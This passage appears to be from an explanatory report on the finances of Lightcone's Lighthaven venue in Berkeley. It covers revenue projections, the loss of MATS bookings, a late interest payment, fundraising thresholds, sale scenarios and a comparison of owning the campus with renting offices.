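Habryka wrote that with the refund, the venue would basically have broken even in 2025, but by his own figures it would still have been about $100,000 short. The $850,000 figure is also approximate. *Lighthaven DC* describes its financial figures as rough, and the same writer's estimate elsewhere of $2 million a year in operating costs would imply a profit of $1.25 million. Lightcone's own accounts are the better guide, and they show the venue covering 60 percent of its interest unless the refund arrives.

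### Revenue in 2026

*Lighthaven DC* also gives the latest projection, $3.5 million in revenue for 2026. It expects this to cover the interest in full, but notes that autumn bookings were sparse. The SneerClub commenter doubted that an 8 percent rise in revenue could increase profit by the 18 percent needed.

Lightcone would need to keep $150,000 of the extra $250,000 in revenue, or 60 cents of each extra dollar. That is possible, because many of a venue's costs stay the same when it adds an event. But between 2024 and 2025, revenue grew by $1.4 million and the amount left for interest grew by only $400,000, or 29 cents of each extra dollar.

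Lightcone's pricing suggests a similar margin. It asks organizations it already works with what they would pay at most, estimates the extra cost of hosting them, and charges the midpoint. On average, the organizers valued their events at twice the extra cost. At that ratio, Lightcone would charge $150,000 for an event that was worth $200,000 to the organizer and added $100,000 to Lightcone's costs. It would keep $50,000, a third of the price, for its fixed costs and interest.

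At that margin, another $250,000 in revenue would add about $80,000 to profit, bringing it to $930,000. If Lightcone also had to pay the property tax, profit would be closer to $630,000. The commenter's doubt therefore seems reasonable.

Lightcone also lost its largest known customer. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, booked the venue for a total of five months in 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the year's revenue. It then decided to move its summer program to its own space. Habryka had expected more growth in 2026, but because of the move he predicted an increase of only $100,000 to $200,000.

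He thought losing MATS would help in the long run, because it paid less per day than almost any other program. MATS paid about $240,000 a month, while Lightcone's other revenue averaged about $285,000 a month over the remaining seven months. At that higher rate, Lightcone would earn $3.4 million in a full year. The comparison is rough, since other groups may have used the campus alongside MATS, but it suggests Lightcone would have to fill nearly all of the vacated time to reach $3.5 million. Sparse autumn bookings make that less likely.

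Higher prices could close the gap more quickly. If every customer paid the maximum instead of the midpoint, the same bookings would bring in a third more, or over $1 million a year. One reader of the 2024 appeal suggested charging regular customers close to their maximum, since they would lose the venue if Lightcone went bankrupt. But some customers would probably leave, and Lightcone deliberately hosts some groups at a discount or for free because it thinks their events are valuable. It also gives up rental income to run its own programs. Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency in November 2025, had a net cost of about $50,000, mainly because Lightcone couldn't rent out the space.

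### The late interest payment

In November 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and a $1 million interest payment due. It negotiated a delay until March 2025, so it had to make two payments within 12 months. Habryka blamed the delay on the disruption to Lightcone's funding after FTX collapsed. He told a reader that if Lightcone failed to make the two payments, it would be close to bankruptcy.

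Lightcone set out to raise $3 million, enough for both payments and its other work, but had raised only slightly over $2 million when the fundraiser ended. Its backup plan was to borrow against the building next door. Habryka found that commercial lenders disliked lending to nonprofits and offered poor rates.

In mid-2025, Lightcone received grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist organizations. Habryka says this money let Lightcone make the late payment without another loan. If so, Lightcone probably paid after the March deadline, and Tallinn gave it more time.

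Lightcone may not be able to count on the EA Infrastructure Fund again. In 2024, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had never applied to it because he helped manage a related fund, a conflict of interest. He still helped manage that fund when Lightcone received the 2025 grant. He expected the EA Infrastructure Fund's new leadership to be more worried about being associated with Lightcone.

Lightcone's posts are inconsistent about which year's interest was late. The main text of the December 2025 appeal refers to the 2024 payment, but a footnote describes a payment deferred from 2023 to 2024. The 2024 date is more likely, because Habryka was already writing about the November deadline and the new March date in late 2024, and the footnote links the delay to the fundraiser that began then. Still, the drop in CFAR's mortgage debt during 2024 would make sense if it had also paid an earlier year's interest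 late.

### The warning that Lightcone would sell

By December 2025, Lightcone had paid the overdue interest but had less than a month's expenses in the bank. Habryka said that with $2 million in donations over the next year, Lightcone could carry on as before. With $1.4 million, it would survive by mortgaging the building next door, which would cost $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost income. Below $1.4 million, he expected Lightcone to shut down and start selling Lighthaven.

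The venue accounted for only a small part of this shortfall. In 2025 it used about $400,000 in donations, not counting the overdue interest, while LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects used about $1.7 million. If the venue had broken even, Lightcone would still have needed most of the money it was asking for. The property was at risk mainly because the organization that ran it might close.

Lightcone appears to have reached the minimum. By June 2026, its donation page on Every.org, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 raised toward a $2 million goal. SFF's 12.5 percent match would add about $182,000, bringing the total to roughly $1.64 million. Donors could also give in other ways, so the final total may have been higher. *Lighthaven DC* describes the fundraiser as successful and the venue as still operating.

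### What a sale would bring in

A sale would probably have left Lightcone with little or no cash. At $20 million, Habryka's estimate of the property's value as a working venue, the whole price would have gone to repaying Slimrock, and Lightcone would have needed other money for brokers' fees and taxes. At $15 million, which he thought a hotel buyer might pay, Lightcone would have needed Slimrock to agree to release the property for less than the debt.

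The higher estimate of $20 million makes sense mainly for a buyer who, like Lightcone, values the events themselves. At that price, the $600,000 that Lighthaven earned before interest in 2025 would be a 3 percent return. An investor who wanted 7 percent, about the rate Lightcone expected to pay on a commercial loan, would offer less than $9 million. That figure isn't an estimate of the sale price, because a hotel company might earn more by raising prices and ending the discounts.

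A sale would still free Lightcone from the interest. The building next door, which had no mortgage, was a more likely source of cash.

### Buying compared with renting

Habryka's original financial case for the purchase depended on the property rising in value. In 2023, he estimated that owning it cost about $1.15 million a year, slightly less than the $1.2 million that smaller offices from WeWork, a company that rents out shared workspace, would cost. His inputs produce roughly the same result:

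| Yearly item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Interest at 5 percent on $20 million | $1.0 million |
| $3.5 million written off over seven years | $0.5 million |
| Upkeep | $0.7 million |
| Total before appreciation | $2.2 million |
| Appreciation at 5 percent on $20 million | -$1.0 million |
| Total after appreciation | $1.2 million |

The write-off spreads the cost of improvements over the time Lightcone expected to benefit from them. Appreciation cancels out all the interest. Without appreciation, the yearly cost would be about $2.2 million, nearly twice the price of the WeWork offices. Each percentage point of appreciation lowers that cost by $200,000, but Lightcone can use this gain to pay bills only if it sells the property or borrows more.

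Habryka's later estimates don't support steady growth of 5 percent. If a hotel buyer would pay only $15 million, that is $1.5 million less than Lightcone had paid two years earlier, even after the renovation. At $20 million, the property had gained $3.5 million in value, which is less than the roughly $6 million Lightcone had spent on repairs and improvements.

WeWork was also an expensive alternative. Landlords were listing ordinary Berkeley offices of a similar size for $780,000 to $900,000 a year. On Habryka's other assumptions, the property would have to appreciate by 6.5 to 7 percent a year for the cost of owning it to match those rents.

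Ordinary offices, however, can't host a residential program or a conference for several hundred people. Lightcone says its bookings are for conferences and residencies, not office space. In late 2024, Habryka told a reader that the venue's running costs per square foot were substantially higher than those of a cheap hotel like the Rose Garden Inn, but substantially lower than those of a dedicated conference center such as the Oakland Marriott.

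Lighthaven is also an imperfect comparison with Lightcone's former offices because the two are used differently. More than 100 people had more or less permanent access to the offices, while Lighthaven has about 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team. The purchase would have been a poor substitute for the offices if Lightcone had only wanted to keep providing desks.

Event revenue, which Habryka's 2023 calculation left out, offset more of the campus's cost than appreciation did. Counting the actual shortfalls and his $500,000 yearly write-off, but no appreciation, the campus cost Lightcone about $1.3 million in 2024 and $900,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is at the top of the cost range for ordinary offices. It would be higher if it included the core staff's work on the venue, and lower if Lightcone wins its property tax exemption.

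In late 2024, Habryka also estimated the project's overall result. He added about $3 million in renovation costs beyond the loan to $1.5 million in operating losses, then subtracted the $2 million that Lightcone would have spent on its old offices over the same period. By this estimate, Lightcone was about $2.5 million worse off, assuming the property was worth the full $20 million. If it was worth $15 million, the loss would be $7.5 million, though Slimrock would share it if Lightcone defaulted.

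### Whether the events justify the cost

Lightcone bought the venue to support work it considers important, so a financial loss doesn't by itself make the purchase a mistake. Habryka estimates the benefit using the same midpoint pricing. If customers value an event at twice its hosting cost and pay one and a half times that cost, they get about $1.33 in value for each dollar they pay. He projected $3.1 million in event revenue for 2025, which would make the events worth about $4.1 million to customers, compared with $3.6 million in costs.

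The estimate relies on customers' own valuations and assumes that all bookings produce the same benefit as those Lightcone priced this way. Customers had a reason to understate their maximum, because a higher answer would raise their bill. Habryka says many raised their estimates after the event. The events would still be worth what they cost if each dollar of revenue represented only $1.16 in value.

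But this measures the benefit to the organizations that rent Lighthaven. Habryka concludes that the venue is worth funding for anyone who already thinks those organizations are worth funding. This measure also covers only one year's costs, so it doesn't show whether the venue will ever make up for what Lightcone spent on the renovation.
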